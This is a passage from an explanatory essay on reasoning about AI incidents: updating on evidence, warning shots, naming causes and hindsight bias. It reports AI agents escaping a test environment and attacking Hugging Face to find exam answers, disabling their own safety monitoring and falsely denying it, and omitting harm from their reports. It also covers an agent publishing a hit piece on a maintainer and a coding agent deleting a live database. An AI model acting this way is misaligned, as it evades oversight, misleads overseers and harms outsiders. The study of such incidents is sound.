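A and B learned almost nothing about their real disagreement from the incident. A's confidence in the fault-tolerant view rises from 90% to 91%, and B's from 10% to 11%, because the two views make a contained incident about equally probable (0.54 and 0.50). More incidents of the same kind would not help. If the system had one every year, and each year were independent of the last, A would approach 0.90 and B would approach 0.10, and they would stay there. So people who expect a steady flow of small AI failures to persuade everyone may be disappointed.

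### Evidence that would separate the two views

After many contained incidents, two explanations survive in the example. Either the system is safe and its safeguards work, or it is unsafe and has been lucky. These make different predictions about how often a failure will get past every safeguard, so serious accidents would eventually settle the matter. There are less costly ways to learn the same thing:

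- An investigator can find out what stopped each incident. A failure that the first of four safeguards caught supports A, and a failure that stopped only because somebody happened to be looking at a screen supports B.
- The operator can cause failures on purpose and count how many the safeguards catch.
- Researchers can compare operators, to see whether the ones with more contained incidents later have more serious accidents or fewer.

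In the Medicare case, a supporter can fairly claim that a safeguard worked only if a barrier kept the agent away from patient records. If there were no records to reach, or the agent had no use for them, then no safeguard contained the incident.

Comparing operators also requires a full count of incidents, which the public does not have. The think tank CNAS (2026) relays a point from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt outsiders than those inside their own systems. The public therefore hears mostly about failures that affected outsiders. This hides the successes of the safeguards, which matter to readers with the fault-tolerant view, and how often agents try to get out, which matters to everyone else.

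### Telling motives from priors

Two people may diverge innocently, because their assumptions differ, or less innocently, because of motivated reasoning. To tell which, it helps to ask where a person's likelihood ratio comes from, as the legal scholar Dan Kahan does in *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*. Someone who weighs evidence well uses standards that do not depend on which conclusion the evidence supports. Someone with confirmation bias gives evidence more weight when it fits what they already believe. A motivated reasoner gives it more weight when it serves some other goal, such as agreeing with their political side.

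Kahan argues that accuracy requires keeping priors out of the likelihood ratio, because a person whose ratio comes entirely from their prior will never change their mind. Jern and colleagues allow a prior to affect the weight of the evidence in some cases. For example, a doctor is right to doubt a test result because it points to a very rare disease. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) similarly argues that a source may well be unreliable if it contradicts most of what a person knows. But Jern and colleagues add that the doctor must still allow some chance that the doubted test was right. Someone who discards unwelcome evidence and counts only the rest will become too confident.

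Motives and priors are hard to tell apart from the outside. A loyal supporter of AI probably also has a high prior that AI is safe, and either the loyalty or the prior could lead them to dismiss an incident. Andrew Little, a political scientist, proved a general result about this in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In his model, for every person whose wishes distort their beliefs, there is a possible person with different priors and no such wishes who would believe exactly the same things after any evidence. We therefore can't tell whether either of two camps is biased by comparing how they react to an incident.

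Kahan prefers to test for the influence of motives by keeping the evidence fixed and changing its political meaning. In one study, his team showed people a film of a protest, and what they had heard the protest was about affected whether they thought the protesters had turned violent. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that the usual designs change other things along with the motive. If researchers describe the same method as reaching an unwelcome conclusion, the reader may also find that conclusion less plausible. If they attach a party's name to a policy, the name also gives the reader information about the policy. The objection seems to apply to at least some of the experiments Kahan relies on.

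Newer experiments avoid the problem in several ways. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked Americans factual questions on topics such as crime and immigration, and had them give answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told each person either that the true figure was higher or that it was lower. Each person considered the two messages equally likely to be true, so neither was evidence of the source's honesty. People still trusted the source more when its message suited their politics.

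Researchers can also create the loyalty themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes research in which Tyler Hubeny and colleagues gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Members of each team were more willing to accept flattering statements about their team's country as true. They could not have known more about that country on average, so the difference must have come from belonging to the team.

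A third test varies the order of information, since a sound reasoner should reach the same belief whichever fact comes first. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, showed Americans real ballot proposals with arguments about them. They found no sign of motivated reasoning, since learning which party backed a proposal had no more effect before reading the arguments than after. In a second study, they assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. People assigned to argue for it were more likely to support it than those assigned to argue against it, by about 7% if they learned their side after reading the information and by nearly 12% if they knew it from the start.

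Together, these experiments show that motivated reasoning is real but less general than people assume. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters because they spend more time arguing. The people journalists quote after an AI incident are in much the same position. That is a reason to examine the lessons they draw more closely, but it does not show that any particular person is reasoning from a motive.

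### Writing predictions down first

People can avoid some of this by settling on a likelihood ratio before they know which side it will help. They start with two claims that cannot both be true, such as "this company's agents stay within their permissions in ordinary use" and "they regularly break out of them". They then list what might happen over the next year, including no incident at all, and write down how probable each outcome is under each claim. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio for that outcome.

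A common inconsistency is becoming more confident in a belief whatever happens. A person's prior must equal the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how probable each one is, so if one outcome would make them more confident, some other possible outcome has to make them less confident. In the worked example, Reader A rises to 0.81 after a contained incident and so has to fall to 0.66 after a year that brings anything else. Reader B has to rise to 0.39 after such a year. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of priors can make that reasonable. Someone is doing the same thing if they take a contained incident as proof that safeguards work, an uncontained one as an isolated mistake and a quiet year as proof that the critics were wrong.

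The arithmetic also limits how far people should change their beliefs after an incident they say they saw coming. If someone gave an event a 90% chance, seeing it happen can raise their probability for any claim by at most a ninth, for example from 60% to 67%. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published an analysis of several AI incidents titled *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Anyone who really knew these incidents would happen should have changed their mind very little, while people who had thought them improbable should have changed theirs the most.

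It is easier to predict how you would change your mind than to follow through. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) gave one group of people facts that bore on political questions and asked for their views. They asked another group what they would think if the same facts were true. The hypothetical group described themselves as quite open-minded. The group given real facts changed their views less than those answers implied, especially when a fact was unfavourable to their side. Writing a prediction down at least lets other people point out when someone hasn't followed it.

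### The warning-shot debate

People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years about "warning shots", meaning failures alarming enough to change minds but short of catastrophe. Several of them said beforehand what such an event would or would not show. They could test those claims in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity exam they were taking.

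In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that if the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions, could not get governments to ban risky research on viruses, a warning shot would not get them to handle the much harder problem of AI. Commenters answered that the pandemic was only one example and that governments had acted firmly in other cases, such as the Y2K computer bug and the September 11 attacks.

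Soares called the Hugging Face breach "a warning shot to not make them smarter" in a Broadband Breakfast report, *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control*. This is consistent with his 2022 forecast, because he was now talking about what people should do, and the forecast was about what governments would do. The early evidence on the forecast is mixed. Within days of the breach, members of Congress had proposed independent security audits and a power for federal authorities to halt AI models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, on Representative Ted Lieu's website. But these were only proposals, and Soares had not said what response would count as adequate or by when. One commenter on his post had been more precise, citing a prediction market that gave a 7% chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously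 by 2028.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a different prediction in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had behaved erratically. A reader's comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Gwern as saying that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so one person's warning shot will be another's trivial bug. People did disagree in July, when Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected replies from readers who thought the breach was a marketing stunt, or who said that a system without intentions was nothing to worry about. But people disagree about almost any incident, so this is weak support for Gwern. The breach also counts against Gwern's assumption that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, because Hugging Face suffered a real attack and many people still used the term.

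Some early writers on AI risk expected no useful warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and describes it as the idea that things would go from seeming fine to being lost quite quickly. The Hugging Face breach counts against that idea if it was a genuine warning. It may still support the same writers' other claims, such as that AI systems would break out of confinement to reach a goal. One incident can support one of a camp's claims and count against another, and an honest assessment has to include both.

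The blogger Scott Alexander comes fairly close to this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He points to *AI 2027*, a forecast he co-wrote, which had argued that training AI systems to complete long tasks would give them goals built around success at the task. He calls the breach a "textbook-perfect example". But he first lists facts that support the other side. The models were taking a hacking exam, OpenAI had turned off some of their usual guardrails, and it may have built the test environment badly. Each of these makes the breach more probable even if AI systems have no general tendency to break rules, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Alexander also says nothing about the breach was conceptually new, which suggests he should not have changed his own view much.

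OpenAI had made the most consequential statement in advance. In its safety framework, updated in April 2025, it promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Platformer. That means being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Platformer thought the models in the Hugging Face incident seemed to qualify. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked, and that week its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for a quick release of the latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI could reasonably argue that one successful attack on one company does not establish an ability against "many" systems. But a threshold is not much use as a commitment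 if nobody can tell, after the best-known AI breach so far, whether a model has crossed it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build advanced AI, had predicted this kind of behaviour. In the model, a warning shot makes developers more afraid of a disaster but does not remove their reason to win the race. A developer that rates its own chances above its rival's may even speed up. Altman's trip fits the model, though he might well have made it anyway. One advantage of the model over vaguer forecasts is that it specifies when a warning shot would slow the race, which is if it led to rules that made companies pay for the harm they risk.

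In some disputes, the two sides have no shared prediction to test. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares Yudkowsky with Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who thinks that arguments about AI destroying humanity have no testable content. Yudkowsky has described a specific event in which a superintelligent AI escapes and leaves a decoy behind to hide its escape. The July models were not superintelligent, so their escape does not test that scenario. Before the two could learn anything from an incident, they would have to agree on a less extreme event that both would count as evidence.

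Other disagreements about the breach are much easier to test. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, calling the breach "clear evidence" that society does not know how to build powerful agents safely. It also quotes Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, who strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's own testing lab. Both condemn OpenAI, but they draw different lessons, because a badly built lab would make the breach probable whatever the models were like. Details of how the lab confined its models, and what the models did to get out, would help decide between them. Platformer reports that OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, six days over July and August to study the breach. Before their 91-page report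 came out, Hobbhahn and Williams could each have written down what they expected it to contain.

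## Choosing which causes to name

Hobbhahn drew a lesson from the Hugging Face breach about how companies build agents, while Williams suspected one badly controlled testing lab. Any incident has many causes, so each may have named a real one.

### What the "but for" test leaves open

Investigators often decide whether something was a cause by asking if the accident would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. For example, but for the dirty sensor, the driverless car would have stopped in time. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter on accident investigation, recommends this kind of reasoning for separating causes from circumstances that happened to be present.

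The test rules out some candidates but does not provide a way to choose among the rest. The pedestrian's decision to go out that evening passes it, and so does the invention of the car. The test can also rule out a fault that did cause the accident, if a second fault would have produced the same accident a moment later.

People therefore narrow the list in other ways, often without noticing. One way is to look for whatever was unusual. In two studies reported in *A Tale of 2 Curries*, people awarded an accident victim more money, and judged the person who caused the accident more negligent, when it followed exceptional rather than routine circumstances. If this carries over to AI, people may blame a new AI system in an office mostly because it is new. Ten years later, when such systems are routine, they may blame the user for the same failure.

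Anyone tracing causes backwards also has to stop somewhere. The rule an investigator uses to decide where, whether explicit or unspoken, is called a stopping rule. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1990 that investigators tend to stop when they run out of information, reach something familiar that seems to explain the accident, or reach something they know how to fix. The causes go back further in each case. An engineer and a lawyer know how to fix different things, so they tend to stop in different places. The Australian government's review of the Medicare breach likewise stopped mostly at laws and procedures, which the government can change.

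### Blaming the worker

Many investigations name a person's error as the cause and look no further. In one five-year period, investigators attributed 75% of fatal aviation accidents to pilot error. People find it easier to imagine a person acting differently than a machine being designed differently, so Morris, Moore and Sim (1999), in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, tested whether "if only" thoughts contribute to such verdicts.

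In an invented accident at a lawnmower factory, a changed assembly line delivers mowers at uneven intervals. Workers start reaching up the line to save time, although the foreman has warned them not to. One of them, Paul, loses his balance and knocks a mower onto some delicate instruments.

The researchers first asked 54 students to rate the effectiveness of two remedies, changing the workers and changing their environment. On a seven-point scale, the students rated changing the environment 5.5 and changing the workers 3.3. Only 13% rated changing the workers higher.

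Next, 58 management students completed the sentence "If only ... this accident would not have happened" and then wrote a plan. Nearly half (47%) wished that Paul had not reached up the line. Of these, 56% proposed changing the workers, compared with 13% of those who wrote about the assembly line. When 93 museum visitors chose between ready-made answers, the figures were 49% and 21%.

This could just mean that people who blame workers do so in both answers. In another experiment, the researchers therefore told 62 students what to think about. Of those who had to finish an "if only" sentence about the worker, 24% preferred changing the workers, compared with 9% of those given a sentence about the assembly line and 12% of those given no sentence. Giving a separate group the remedy first did not affect which "if only" thought they favoured, so the thought seems to lead to the remedy rather than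 the reverse.

The evidence for the "human error" fallacy is thinner than its reputation might suggest. With about 20 students in each group, the gap between 24% and 9% is roughly three people. Even the students who had to think about Paul rated redesigning the line slightly higher on average than changing the workers. The researchers had also written the story so that changing the workers would be the worse remedy, though in some real accidents it is the better one. Morris and Moore (2000), in *The lessons we (don't) learn*, found that pilots learned more from near accidents when they thought about what they themselves could have done better. Having to answer to superiors hindered this learning.

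So an investigation can name the person, but it may be a mistake to stop there. Dekker (2002) argues in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* that pointing out where people went wrong explains little and may not prevent a repeat. In the factory, investigators would still want to know why reaching up the line seemed sensible to Paul. An AI investigation can also stop too early if it concludes only that "the model misbehaved".

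"If only" thoughts can also serve as excuses. In a review of the research, Byrne (2016) notes that people use them to deny that they had control ("if I had known"), in settings from political speeches to accident safety reports.

### One accident, three methods

Professional investigators use formal methods partly to avoid stopping too soon, but different methods lead them to different causes. One example is the disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, when a Union Carbide chemical plant released a poisonous gas that killed at least 2,000 people. The table draws on the account in *Engineering a Safer World*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

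| Method | What investigators look for | What they would find at Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | The steps that led to the harm, in order | A worker washed some pipes without a safety disk in place. Water leaked into a tank, which exploded, and the wind carried the gas into the surrounding area. |
| Layers of defence | Why each safeguard failed to stop the accident | Managers had switched off the cooling unit to save money and reset the temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C to match. The water curtain reached 50 feet at most, and the gas came out at 108 feet. |
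| Systems approach | Who was supposed to keep the plant safe, at every level, and why their control weakened | Demand had fallen and the company wanted smaller losses. Managers halved the maintenance and operating staff and cut the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Nobody made sure that the faults in a safety audit got fixed. |

The idea of layers comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. The systems approach is Leveson's own. Union Carbide and the Indian government both blamed the worker, as the chain of events would suggest. Leveson considers the worker's role minor, because by then almost any small error could have set off a disaster.

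The Hugging Face breach can be told in the same three ways. One account follows the chain of events, in which agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat, found one another and attacked an outside company. Another focuses on failed defences, because a supposedly isolated test environment had ways out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is closest to the systems approach. Drawing on OpenAI's own technical account, it reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. Someone who read only that article would probably conclude that OpenAI needs better management, while someone who read only about the agents might think it needs better models.

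### Does the method decide the answer?

In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals. Their paper, *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, argues that the causes an investigation finds reflect the manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. Those causes then typically become a list of specific problems to fix. The researchers did not give the same accident to teams with different manuals, so they did not measure how much the choice of manual affects the causes found.

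Even a balanced investigation method has assumptions. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) reports that the Swedish nuclear industry had used a method since the 1990s that requires equal attention to people, organisation and technology. That is a reasonable precaution, but an investigator who follows it will probably report something under each of the three, even after an accident that was mostly caused by one.

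No method can completely remove the choice of which causes to name. Before an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot entered "R" into the flight computer when he should have entered "ROZO", and the plane turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes this, but Leveson lists seven explanations of it, all plausible, including a rushed pilot, a chart that did not match the computer's database, poor training and the lack of an international standard.

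However, some explanations of an accident turn out better than others. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilot landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and introduced a fix meant to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. Investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changing the aircraft's design. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. Those who had named the design as a cause had reason to expect another accident, while the company thought it had dealt with the cause.

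A causal story is therefore easier to judge if it predicts what will happen once someone fixes the named cause. Systems accounts are often weak on this point. Almost every company cuts costs at some point, so an investigator who looks for cost-cutting behind an accident will usually find it. To show that it mattered, the investigator would have to compare the plant with others that made similar cuts and had no accident. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about Three Mile Island, where analysts revised the first diagnosis after comparing the accident with earlier related incidents. Leveson has some evidence of this kind for Bhopal, where a similar leak a year earlier did not have the same results.

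### Agent or tool

After an AI incident, people can name the model, its instructions, the company that built it, the organisation that deployed it or the person using it as the cause, but those involved rarely name themselves. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) cites a report that blamed an AI coding system for outages at Amazon's cloud business, which Amazon attributed to user error. It also describes a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, in which families say an algorithm denied patients necessary care. UnitedHealth says the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made the decisions.

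People also have to decide whether to describe the system as an agent with aims of its own or as a tool that did what someone had set it up to do. This was the main issue in a dispute in February 2026. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the program's maintainers, rejected it. A long post then appeared on the agent's website accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". The Wall Street Journal reported that an AI had bullied an engineer.

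The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, answered that stories like this came from people with an interest in making AI look autonomous. In its experience, the apparent autonomy disappears once researchers disclose exactly what they told the system to do. It asked whether someone had told this system to react angrily, and whether Shambaugh was part of an experiment. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also raised doubts, noting that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

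A few days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's account in a post that the AI Incident Database has archived (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and said they had mostly left the agent alone, sending it replies of five to ten words. The operator also shared a file describing the agent's personality, which included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!"

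Each side could find support in this. The Internet Governance Project was right that the instructions mattered, but it seems to have been wrong to suspect a laboratory experiment. The other side could point out that, if the operator is telling the truth, nobody told the agent to attack anyone, and the same file included an instruction not to be an "asshole".

The file also makes it hard to separate the causes. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. If the agent added that line, the instructions were partly the model's work. There was also no single model to blame, because the operator switched between models from several companies, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. The AI Incident Database lists MJ Rathbun both as one of the system's deployers and as one of the systems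 involved.

Shambaugh put odds on the competing explanations, which few people do after an incident. He thought it 75% likely that the agent acted on its own, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a person was pretending to be an agent. He said his main lesson, that personal harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace, holds whichever is true. That seems right for the first two explanations, but the choice of remedy depends on which is true. Penalties for operators would help most if the operator directed the attack, and limits on agents rewriting their own instructions would help only if the agent had rewritten its own.

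### "Benign" over-persistence

In October 2026 OpenAI had to describe a similar problem. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which the company's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were only trying too hard to finish a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

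This reading has some basis. OpenAI has separately described a model that makes repeated attempts at an objective over a long time, and has said that this persistence can expose security weaknesses. But "benign" is a claim about the agents' aims, and it is also the most comfortable reading for the company that made them. Someone who worries about AI systems escaping control could describe the same events as an agent removing its guard and lying about it.

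Agents give false accounts of ordinary accidents too, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence for the darker reading, the false denial. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that one Google model's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful test runs, and an OpenAI model's did so in 18 of 49. Few of these runs had anything to do with monitoring. If agents often misreport mundane mistakes, one false denial is weak evidence that an agent was hiding a plan.

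The two readings make different predictions. An agent that is only persistent should leave the monitoring alone when the monitoring does not interfere with its task. If agents weakened it anyway, persistence would not explain much. OpenAI could test this.

### How people divide the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three experiments with 1,153 people on how much they blame an AI system, its developer and its user. In the first, an AI system rejects a job applicant, Taylor. Some participants read that the system gave no reason, others that it rejected Taylor for lacking experience, and others that it rejected her for being a woman. They then rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 6, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less.

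An ordinary explanation made no difference to blame. A sexist explanation raised blame for the developer and the company using the system, but not for the system itself. In the second experiment, a hospital's AI system classed Taylor as a non-urgent patient, and in some versions she died of a heart attack. Her death increased blame for the developer, the system and, most of all, the hospital. Across the three experiments, unfairness and harm had little or no effect on how much people blamed the system.

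Blame for the machine depended more on whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their rating blamed the system less. Those who considered AI systems suitable targets blamed them about as much as they blamed the humans. People explained their ratings after giving them, so some may have been justifying a number they had already picked. The researchers also tried to change how autonomous the system seemed, but failed, so they could not test whether perceived autonomy was the reason. Still, the results suggest that two people can react differently to the same AI failure because they already held different views about machines.

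Philosophers and lawyers often dismiss blaming machines as scapegoating that protects the people in charge. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but think investigators can still use public blame to decide where to look for causes. For example, when people say they do not understand how a system works, Killoran and Park would check whether its makers explained it badly. This might help, but people can be confused about a system that its makers explained well, and Killoran and Park have not tested whether the complaints lead investigators to the right causes.

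### The Minab school strike

The most serious current dispute over causes concerns a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission's count of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target.

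AI was central to some accounts from early on. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who named four causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists all four in its text but only AI in its headline. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) adds ignored warnings to the list.

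Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may be right, but AI could also be a cause. If the person approved a recommendation they would not have reached alone, the strike would not have happened without the AI system.

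More than one of the causes on Bloomberg's list could have contributed to the strike. Old images could have led Maven to recommend the school, and with fewer staff, nobody may have had time to notice. People dispute whether human analysts with the same images and their usual hours of work would have spotted the school. If they would have, the strike would not have happened without the reliance on AI; otherwise, the old images would have led to it either way.

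The Pentagon probably knows more about this than it has said. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that an independent investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers wanted the results made public. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released them. Until it does, anyone who names a single cause for the strike is going beyond the evidence, whether they say "the AI did it" or "a human decided".

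### Running the incident again

After an AI incident, investigators can sometimes give the model the same task many times and change one factor, so they can see what happens without that factor instead of having to imagine it. Plane crash investigators can't do this, because they can't repeat the flight with the same pilot and one thing changed.

Wang and colleagues did this for 96 publicly reported incidents, using a system they call ROGUE-AI. They read each report as a claim that some hazard led an agent to cause harm. For each one, they then built two offline simulations meant to differ only in that hazard. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The agent's tests used the live database in one simulation and a temporary database in the other.

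Agents built on five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of runs without it. For the Medicare breach, they did so in 14 of 15 runs with the hazard and none of 30 without. The researchers designed the simulations without the hazard so that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm, which makes the contrast less impressive. But the higher figures mean that many of these incidents were not flukes, since ordinary agents with ordinary tasks often make the same mistakes.

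The researchers also say they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 simulations. This counts any simulation in which at least one run ended in harm, including runs with older models and runs after the researchers adjusted the simulation. In the main runs with the five current models, they reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108.

Differences between the simulated situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the five models explained only 2%. This seems to support people who blame the surroundings rather than the model. However, the five models were of roughly the same generation, and differences between models would probably have explained more if the researchers had compared a wider range. Older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that none of the five did, and a newer model caused harm less often than any of the five in the simulations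 it completed.

The researchers then took 208 harmful runs, went back to the first harmful step and let the same model choose again after a single change. In 118 runs, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 runs) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53). In 42 runs, the agent had seen the hazard and went ahead whatever the researchers changed. In 62 runs, two or more changes each worked. Those runs had several causes even under controlled conditions, so someone would still have to choose which to name.

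Researchers can also use reruns to compare remedies. One remedy is to repeat the rule in the user's message, which is roughly like retraining an employee. In the simulations where agents caused harm most often, they still did so in 67% to 80% of runs with this remedy. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence worked better for all five models, and cut the harm to 1 run in 40 for one of them.

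When a report named several causes, the researchers labelled the incident with the one closest to the agent's decision, which leaves out causes such as budgets and management. They also worked without the companies' logs, so each simulation depends on a public report, which can be wrong. One headline said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. Twelve simulations never reproduced the harm, mostly because the reports left out what had led up to it.

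The researchers could recreate only the first step of the Hugging Face breach, in which agents that could not finish their tasks began to ask one another for help. Of 35 such agents, 11 posted on a shared message board when a settings file listed it, and none did in runs where the file listed something else. That fits Williams's suspicion of the lab, since one line in its settings could have been enough to start the agents talking. But in another version, 39 of 50 stuck agents messaged each other even though the researchers had told them not to, which is closer to what worries Hobbhahn.

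## Judging what could have been foreseen

At the time of OpenAI's monitoring alert on 27 June, the company's staff did not know that the Hugging Face breach would follow. Whether they should have foreseen it depends on how the alert looked then. Readers who know about the breach will find that hard to judge because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know its outcome.

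### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the experiments that started research on this bias. A medical journal later reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but fought well in their own mountains, while the British commanders were used to fighting on plains.

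Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a last sentence that gave one of four outcomes as what had really happened, so three of those groups read a false ending. Everyone then divided 100% among the four outcomes, according to how probable the passage made them. These are the average answers from one set of 100 students:

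| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who read an ending judged it more probable than students who read none did, whichever ending it was. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and the cases of two patients in therapy. Reading an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average.

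The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those who read no ending.

These students may just have been using everything they had read. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 others to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered, and those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Similarly, anyone reviewing an AI incident has to work out how things looked to people who did not know the outcome.

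### Three forms of the bias

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, separate three things that people tend to lump together:

- People misremember their own forecast. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.
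- People see the outcome as inevitable. This is a belief about the world, that things could not have gone otherwise.
- People think the outcome was foreseeable. This is a belief about what they, or someone else, could have known.

The three do not always go together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards what had happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. After an AI incident, it therefore helps to ask separately what someone predicted, whether things could have gone differently and whether anyone could have foreseen the incident.

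### How large the effect is

Researchers usually report the size of the bias as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by how much individual answers typically vary. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and 0.5 is considered medium.

The largest replication supports Fischhoff. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated his experiment on whether people can ignore a known ending, with 890 people, and found an average *d* of 0.60. It also repeated a related experiment on judgements about the future, from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977), with another 608 people, and found an average *d* of 0.40.

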